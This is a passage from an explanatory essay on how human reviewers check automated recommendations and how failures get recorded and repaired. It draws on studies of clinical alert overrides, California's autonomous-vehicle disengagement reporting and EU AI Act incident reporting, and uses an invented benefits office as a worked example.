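Another way to make reviewers think is to ask for their decision before showing them the system's. Tao and colleagues took the general idea of useful friction from *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. In its experiment, 199 people recruited online were asked to change the ingredients of meals to reduce the carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI. In one version, people chose an ingredient first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In the others, the suggestion appeared after a delay or only if people asked for it. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

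Judging claims unaided first could take the benefits office much longer. If an officer needs six minutes to judge a claim unaided and two to check a recommendation, forty flags would take four hours instead of 80 minutes. The model would then provide a second opinion without saving any work on those claims, although the office bought it to save work. Writing reasons takes less time. Among Tao's students who did not accept every suggestion, those giving reasons spent about 22 seconds longer on each one. Neither experiment compares the two methods directly, so it isn't clear which prevents more mistakes for the time it takes.

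Judging first can also make a reviewer stubborn. An officer who has recorded "release" and then sees a score of 0.82 may look for reasons to keep her answer, even when the score reflects something she missed. The results on defending a position suggest that she is more likely to do this if she expects to be held accountable for her first judgement. An office could reduce the risk by treating that judgement as a draft and keeping it out of her performance review.

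If officers see only flagged claims, hiding the score does not make their judgement independent, because they already know that the model flagged every claim they open. DWP's control-group referrals avoid this problem, but they require staff to review claims that the model did not flag as risky.

Researchers also have people answer before seeing the advice, so that they can measure whether the advice changes the answer. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 reliance experiments they reviewed took people through the decision in more than one step. If answering first makes people rely less on the advice, many of these experiments could understate over-reliance in offices where the score is on the screen from the start. In the same review, the measures that researchers tried improved people's reliance in seven studies, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six, which is a reason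 not to expect too much from any single change to the screen.

If an office doesn't have time for officers to record a judgement on every claim before seeing the score, it could ask for one on a random one in twenty claims. An officer with forty flagged claims in a morning would do this for two of them, which would take about eight extra minutes. Over a few months, the records would show how often officers change their minds after seeing the score.

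## How are the system's failures recorded, and do the records lead to repair?

When the benefits officer releases a payment because the employer's return covers five weeks, she corrects only that decision. Unless somebody changes the model, it will also flag the next claim with a five-week return. The systems team could change it, but they have no reason to open this claimant's file, where her override reason is stored.

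A failure record is a report written for those people. In the invented office, a usable one might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Input | Employer's return covers 5 weeks. Claimant declared 4 weeks. |
| Recommendation | Score 0.82, hold payment and investigate. Model version 3.1. |
| What was wrong | Flag treats the fifth week's pay as undeclared earnings. |
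| How it was noticed | Officer compared the payslips with the return. |
| Harm | None here. Two similar claims held for three weeks each. |
| Who must act | Systems team to correct the earnings comparison and reply by 30 June. |

Engineers need the input and the version number to rerun the claim and reproduce the fault. Knowing how the officer noticed it helps them judge how many other cases went unnoticed, since an officer who didn't open the payslips would have missed this one. Knowing the harm helps them decide what to fix first. If the record doesn't name anyone who must act, each reader can assume that somebody else is dealing with it.

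The officer can see that the two earnings figures cover different periods, but it is the engineers' job to find out whether the fault lies in the model or in the data it receives.

Many overrides don't need a failure record. In the same claim, the model correctly detected that a bank account also appeared on another claim, and the officer resolved this using the sister's letter. The model had no access to the letter, so there was no malfunction to repair. If the office uses one text box for both override reasons and fault reports, somebody has to read the entries to find the faults.

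### Complaints in the override box

After a student at Partners HealthCare in Boston happened to find five malfunctioning alerts in override comments, researchers there searched the comments systematically. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) studied what working clinicians typed when they overrode rule-based alerts between May 2015 and March 2017. Of the 282 alert rules that fired in that period, 120 had at least ten comments.

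One researcher read up to 50 comments per rule and checked them against patients' charts and the rule's logic, and a second researcher reviewed the findings. They called a rule broken if it had produced at least one alert contrary to its own logic, and improvable if it had at least once failed to account for an important fact in the chart. They found 62 rules broken, 13 improvable and 45 sound. Since a single bad alert was enough, some of the broken rules may have worked well most of the time.

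One broken rule was meant to warn about low or missing potassium results in patients taking digoxin, a heart drug. It also fired when the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed", which describes a damaged blood sample. One clinician wrote, "Inappropriate warning as K [potassium] is 4.3." Another rule recommended beta blockers to patients who were already taking the beta blocker carvedilol, because the software listed it under a different drug class. Comments on that rule included "you are stupid" and "On carvedilol!!!!!!!"

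Clinicians often write override comments as if somebody will read them. But hospitals keep override reasons mostly for audits, and Aaron and colleagues point out that the comments often never reach the person they seem to address.

Few organisations can investigate every rule, so the researchers tested three ways of choosing which to look at first. The first ranked rules by the share of their alerts that had drawn a comment. The second used the share of comments containing words or punctuation that expressed irritation, based on the researchers' own list. For the third, a researcher labelled ten comments per rule as worth investigating or not, and used them to train a classifier, a statistical model that sorted the rest.

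They compared the rankings by AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a ranking places a randomly chosen faulty rule above a randomly chosen sound one. Suppose rules A and B are faulty, C and D are sound, and a method ranks them A, C, B, D. The method correctly orders three of the four pairs of a faulty and a sound rule (A above C, A above D, B above D) but places B below C, so its AUC is 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0.5.

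| How the rules were ranked | AUC | Faulty rules in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.5 | About 12 |
| Share of alerts with a comment | 0.487 | 8 |
| Share of comments with irritated words | 0.723 | 16 |
| Share of comments picked out by the classifier | 0.738 | 17 |

Here "faulty" covers both the broken and the improvable rules, 75 in all. Pairing each faulty rule with each of the 45 sound rules gives 3,375 pairs, and the list of irritated words put about 2,440 of them in the right order. The number of comments did not help identify faulty rules, probably because clinicians also comment on sound alerts, for instance to explain why a patient is an exception. The classifier did only slightly better than the word list and took much more work.

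These scores may be somewhat too high. The researchers compiled the word list from the same hospitals' comments, so it could perform worse elsewhere. They also decided which rules were faulty by following up the comments, so they could have counted a faulty rule as sound if its comments were bland. The method also needs comments with some content. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that 68% of typed entries at two Saudi hospitals were meaningless, so the method would have had little usable text there.

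The 75 faulty rules are a minimum, because nobody investigated the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments. Comments also can't reveal an alert that should appear but doesn't, since there is nothing to override. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) found that this kind of fault is particularly hard to detect and that malfunctions in general often last a long time. However, comments can expose a rule that has been wrong since the day it was installed, which hospitals would miss if they only watched for sudden changes in the number of alerts.

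The evidence that comments lead to repair is encouraging but limited. After the maintenance team corrected the potassium rule, its alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week. The team also stopped a third rule from issuing blood-test alerts for patients who used cyclosporine only as eye drops, but the number of alerts did not change significantly. The team had already fixed the carvedilol problem before the researchers investigated. Aaron and colleagues describe only these three cases in detail and don't report how many of the 75 faulty rules the hospitals repaired.

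The maintenance team now receives a daily email with every override comment from the previous 24 hours and the irritated ones highlighted. The 120 rules had drawn 36,369 comments in 22 months, or about 55 a day, with an average length of 25 characters, so one person could read a day's comments in a few minutes.

### Finding out why an alert fails

Larger collections of records can show which alerts to examine without showing what is wrong with them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 pop-up alerts at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, over six months of 2023. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides, which gave the hospital a short list to start from.

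The researchers took the list to a panel of more than thirty doctors, nurses, pharmacists and technical staff. The panel could explain several of the alerts. For example, one prompted doctors to verify a patient's medications, but it fired if they opened that part of the record before the pharmacist had finished with it. Four of the eight alerts with consistently high numbers of overrides existed mainly to satisfy regulatory requirements, so the hospital couldn't simply switch them off.

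The panel didn't recognise an alert about isolating infectious patients, which had risen sharply in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to the software. Interviews with people who worked with the alert revealed several causes, including the end of universal masking for COVID-19 at about that time. An engineer with only the code and the override counts would have struggled to discover these causes, and one nurse's override reason might not have helped much either.

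Al Wahsh and colleagues use "malfunction" for any undesired output, including an alert that appears at the wrong moment, so their results aren't directly comparable with the Boston figures. Their approach also takes a lot of expert time, so thirty experts can discuss a dozen alerts but can't read every comment on 1,500.

Language models may reduce the work of reading such records. At Stanford Hospital, a statistical model called the Epic Deterioration Index scored how likely patients were to get worse. On four medical units, a score above 65 triggered an alert, and doctors and nurses then assessed the patient together. They recorded why the patient was deteriorating and what they would do, by ticking boxes or typing under "Other". From January 2021 to November 2022 they typed 778 comments.

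In *Leveraging ChatGPT for thematic analysis of medical best practice advisory data*, Jeong, Smith and colleagues (2025) discarded 153 of these comments as uninformative and left out others that didn't clearly answer either question. A person and GPT-5 then independently sorted the remaining 560 by topic. They agreed on 82% of the comments about causes and 83% of those about actions.

Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. For the comments about causes, chance would have produced agreement of about 25%. Kappa is the share of the remaining 75 percentage points that the two coders achieved, or (0.82 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.76. For actions it was 0.78. Researchers conventionally call values in this range "substantial" agreement. Both values are slightly high because the person and the model had discussed their disagreements on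 a fifth of the comments included in the final figures. When the researchers uploaded the comments as a spreadsheet instead of pasting them as text, kappa dropped to between 0.2 and 0.4.

The form's wording is a bigger problem for anyone trying to repair the scoring model. It asked clinicians to explain why the patient was deteriorating, which assumes that the score was right. A comment such as "Patient is fine, score is wrong" answers neither question, so the researchers may have left out some of the comments that developers most needed. They probably kept a few, because GPT-5 grouped some of the leftover comments under "Error" and "Data Correction". A hospital could learn much more from the same method by adding "Problem with the score" to the list of topics and sending those comments to whoever maintains the model.

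### Drivers who take over from automated cars

California has the longest public record of people stepping in when an automated system fails. Since 2014, companies have tested automated cars on its roads with a driver on board who can take control. The software in such cars generally combines machine-learned models with written rules. An old regulation in the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, required companies to report annually on every "disengagement", meaning that the technology had failed or that safety required the driver to take over. The report had to explain where each one happened, who or what initiated it and what caused it, in language that a non-technical person could follow.

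The state didn't prescribe standard terms for causes, so companies used their own. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) matched the disengagement reports for 2015 to 2019 with crash reports, and the researchers had to devise their own categories. They classed 19 (46%) of the takeovers that preceded a crash as "operator precaution", a label that shows the driver was worried but not what the car was doing. Some takeovers that companies described in crash reports were missing from the disengagement reports.

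Researchers disagree about how good the descriptions were. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021), which uses software to extract causes and effects from the reports for 2014 to 2020, calls the data "thorough and specific". *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) objects that the data do not reveal the underlying cause of a failure, which would take access to the car's logs. Both could be right. "Driver took over because the car braked late for a cyclist" is specific, but an engineer can't tell from it whether the car failed to see the cyclist or misjudged the distance.

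Even clear descriptions need sorting when there are thousands of them. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, used software to group the 2023 descriptions by similarity and then labelled each group by hand. If each company has its own stock phrases, these groups may partly reflect which company wrote the report.

The number of disengagements was also a poor measure of safety, because a company could lower it by telling drivers to intervene less or by changing when the software handed control back to the driver. A cautious company whose drivers intervened more often would look less safe than a company that took more risks.

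California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) abolished the disengagement reports in April 2026. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and included routine and precautionary takeovers. Companies must now report only when a test driver takes over in response to a system failure, which the DMV defines as a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. This requirement began 120 days after the regulations took effect, or in late August if they took effect on approval.

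The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* requires companies to file these reports every month. Each report must give the date, the time, the location to four decimal places and the underlying causes. Companies must report a failure even if a simulation suggests that nothing bad would have happened.

The new rule should produce fewer trivial reports, but it leaves more to the company's judgement. Suppose a driver grabs the wheel because the car is drifting towards a cyclist. The old rule required a report if she decided that safety required her to take over. Under the new rule, the company first has to decide whether the system failed, and it might conclude that the software was working normally and the driver was just careful. Some takeovers that go unreported for this reason could be early signs of a real fault.

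The form may also bring back vague descriptions. The regulation calls for a plain-language account of the causes, with enough detail for a non-technical reader. The California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* repeats that instruction, then has companies enter numbers from a list of nine causes, such as 1 for a software issue and 4 for weather. A company could easily read this as permission to enter only a number. Such reports would be much easier to count than the old ones, but they would not contain enough detail to guide a repair.

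If the DMV sends a company a formal request for more information about a dangerous incident, the company may have to supply the software version, all the contributing factors, video, and the steps it has taken to prevent a repeat. Those answers would make a good record of the failure, but the DMV has to know enough about the incident to ask for them.

Companies must file some of the other new reports whether or not anyone decides that something went wrong. Companies testing cars must report every time the system brakes harder than a set threshold on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more, and state what object, if any, the system identified as the reason for braking. They must also report driverless cars that get stuck in traffic lanes and need a person to move them. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous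 Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the DMV had previously learned of such cases only from social media and the news.

The Assembly's briefing also describes two faults that companies did repair, both after crashes rather than after the routine annual reports. In October 2021, a test car run by Pony.ai hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. Federal investigators traced the shutdown to tiny rounding errors, which a diagnostic check could mistake for a wrong location, and noted that the company had corrected the code immediately after the crash. Cruise recalled its software to fix unnecessary hard braking after complaints and several rear-end collisions.

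### Serious incidents under the AI Act

The European Union also plans to collect reports of failures, but only the worst ones. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or sell them under their own name, to report serious incidents to national authorities. As the law firm DLA Piper (2025) sets out, an incident is serious if it leads directly or indirectly to any of these:

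- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

DLA Piper adds that industry has criticised many of the terms as vague. The European Commission's 2025 draft guidance gives examples of malfunctions, including misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. These malfunctions are reportable only if they lead to one of the listed harms.

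Most of the invented office's failures would therefore stay out of the reporting system. A claimant who waits three extra weeks for her money because of a five-week return has been harmed, but her case is probably not a "serious incident". If the model flagged foreign nationals more often without good reason, the office might be breaching equality law, and the supplier might then have to report it. But to discover this, somebody would have to compare many claims, using the minor failures that the Act doesn't require anyone to report.

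It is unclear whether the duty already applies. Article 73 was due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed the core rules for high-risk systems, which A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) identifies as Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act. Article 73 is in a different chapter, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the amendments don't change the starting dates of duties they don't address. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists the duty as in force since 2 August for AI in certain regulated products.

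So the duty seems to be formally in force. But a supplier could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules start in December 2027 or later, and a deployer could make the same argument about the right to an explanation. For now, it would be unwise to treat a lack of reports as evidence of no serious incidents.

The European Commission wants the reports to help authorities detect risks early, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*. When an office buys its model, this depends on the officer noticing the fault and telling her managers, the managers telling the supplier, and the supplier deciding that the fault is serious enough to report to the authority.

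### Failures that nobody records

Some failures are lost at every stage between the model's mistake and a usable record. Suppose the invented office's model makes 500 wrong recommendations in a year, and officers notice 40% of them, write up half of those, and include enough detail for an engineer in 60% of their reports. The office would then have usable records of 60 of the 500 mistakes.

| Stage | Share that gets through | Number left |
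|---|---|---|
| The model makes a wrong recommendation | | 500 |
| An officer notices | 40% | 200 |
| The officer writes a report | 50% | 100 |
| The report is usable | 60% | 60 |

The office ends the year with 60 usable reports, covering 12% of the failures. If a better form raised the share of usable reports from 60% to 90%, the office would have 90 the following year, even if the model made just as many mistakes. A manager who judged the model by the number of usable reports would think it had got worse.

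The 60 are also unlikely to be typical, because officers will report faults that are obvious from the file, such as the five-week return, far more often than faults they can't check, such as the model's tendency to treat people who move often as suspicious.

People may be worse at catching large errors than small ones. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* summarises an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, in which 292 students at a Swiss university predicted how well other people had done in a maths test. They received estimates from a statistical model or from other people, and some could adjust the estimates. The students were less likely to adjust an estimate with a large error than one with a small error, whether it came from the model or from people. When they did adjust estimates with large errors, they tended to change them by less.

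One possible explanation is that the large errors concerned people whose profiles misled both the model and the students. An officer is better placed because she can open the payslips, and a discrepancy of £2,000 may be harder to overlook than one of £20. The students also had to correct estimates, not report faults. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that people are more likely to catch serious errors.

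Suppose 100 of the office's 500 wrong recommendations are large errors and 400 are small. If officers notice 20% of the large ones and 45% of the small ones, they still notice 200. With the same shares of written and usable reports as before, the office gets 6 usable reports of large errors and 54 of small ones. Large errors are 20% of the failures but only 10% of the usable reports, so an engineer who worked from those reports would underestimate their share by half.

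To count the failures it is missing, the office has to look at cases that nobody complained about. Suppose that officers accepted 6,000 recommendations during the year, including the 300 wrong ones they didn't notice. The office picks 400 of the accepted cases at random and has experienced staff decide them again from the original files. If they find 20 wrong recommendations, the error rate in the sample is 5%, which gives an estimate of 300 wrong recommendations among the 6,000.

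The estimate is uncertain because another sample of 400 might have contained 14 errors or 27. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400), or about 2.1 percentage points either way, so the true number of unnoticed failures is probably between 170 and 430. To halve the margin, the office would have to re-review four times as many cases. The rough estimate is still useful because an office that had seen only its 60 reports could easily have believed that failures were rare.

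The staff who re-review the cases should not see the score, the system's explanation or the first officer's decision, because these could lead them into the same mistake. They will still miss some errors. If they catch only 80%, the 20 errors they found suggest that the sample contained 25, and the estimate for the year rises from 300 to 375. The office can measure the share they catch by including some cases where it already knows the right answer.

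To add the failures that officers noticed, the office should re-review a sample of the year's overrides too. If officers overrode every wrong recommendation they noticed, those 200 cases are among the overrides, but so are cases where the model was right and the officer was wrong. The office also needs to check some claims that the model never flagged, as DWP does with its control group. Otherwise it will find people the model wrongly suspected but not overpayments the model missed.

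Sampling can measure how often the model fails, but it is a slow way to check a repair. Suppose the engineers correct the earnings comparison and the next sample of 400 contains 12 errors instead of 20. A drop from 5% to 3% could easily be chance with samples of this size. The engineers can get a much quicker answer by running the dozen five-week claims from the failure records through the new version, but only if the officers recorded the inputs. If the earnings gap still pushes up those scores, the repair hasn't worked.
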